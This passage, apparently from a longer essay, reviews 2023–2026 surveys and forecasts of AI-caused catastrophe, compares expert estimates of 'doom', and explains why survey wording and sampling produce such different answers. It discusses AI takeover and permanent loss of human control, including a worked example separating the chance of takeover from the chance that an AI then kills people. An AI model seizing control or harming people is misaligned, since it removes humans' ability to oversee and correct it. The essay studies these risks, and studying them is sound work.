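More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) in May and June. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert's answer depended strongly on how fast AI improves before 2030.

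| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress here means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress means it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI accounted for most of the danger.

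In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters from the same panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone can consistently believe that AI will probably be beneficial and that there is a 10% chance of disaster.

These forecasters have sometimes underestimated how fast AI improves. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI has already helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One early success does not prove that the forecast was wrong, but it makes the slow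 column of the table look less relevant.

Researchers' alarm has also become more visible. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

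### Why the forecasts differ

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of doom from AI, ranging from below 0.01% by the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% by Roman Yampolskiy, who studies whether people can control AI. The estimates differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of control or any lasting catastrophe. An AI takeover that left everybody alive would count as doom in the second sense but not the first.

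Survey results also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the 2023 researchers. Their mean answer was 50.5%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend a talk on the subject. In contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers that most are not very concerned.

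Wording can change the answers too. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question described it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of such effects in surveys of this kind. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expected disaster.

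Nearly all the questions also combine the chance that AI takes over with the chance that it then kills people. Suppose two experts both put the risk of mass death from a takeover at 10%. One might think a takeover has a 12.5% chance of happening and, if it happens, an 80% chance of causing mass death. The other might put those chances at 50% and 20%. Their answers would be the same even though they disagree widely about how likely an AI would be to spare people after taking over. None of the published questions covers what would happen to other species after a takeover.

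Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about human extinction or similar catastrophes with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and what they say in an interview may not be why they hold their views.

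Discussion has so far done little to reduce disagreements about causes, though they should shrink as evidence arrives. Sceptical and worried forecasters spent months working through the question together and ended almost as far apart as they began. Their estimates for this century differed by about 20 percentage points, and they expected that answering the best questions they could find would close that gap by only about 1 point. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the worried group gave 40%.

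In conversations about AI companions, Koçak and colleagues found more disagreement over values and definitions, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as real human connection. The dispute over wild animals is also partly about values and definitions. Better science might show what a frog feels, but it could not settle how many pleasant days make up for a painful death.
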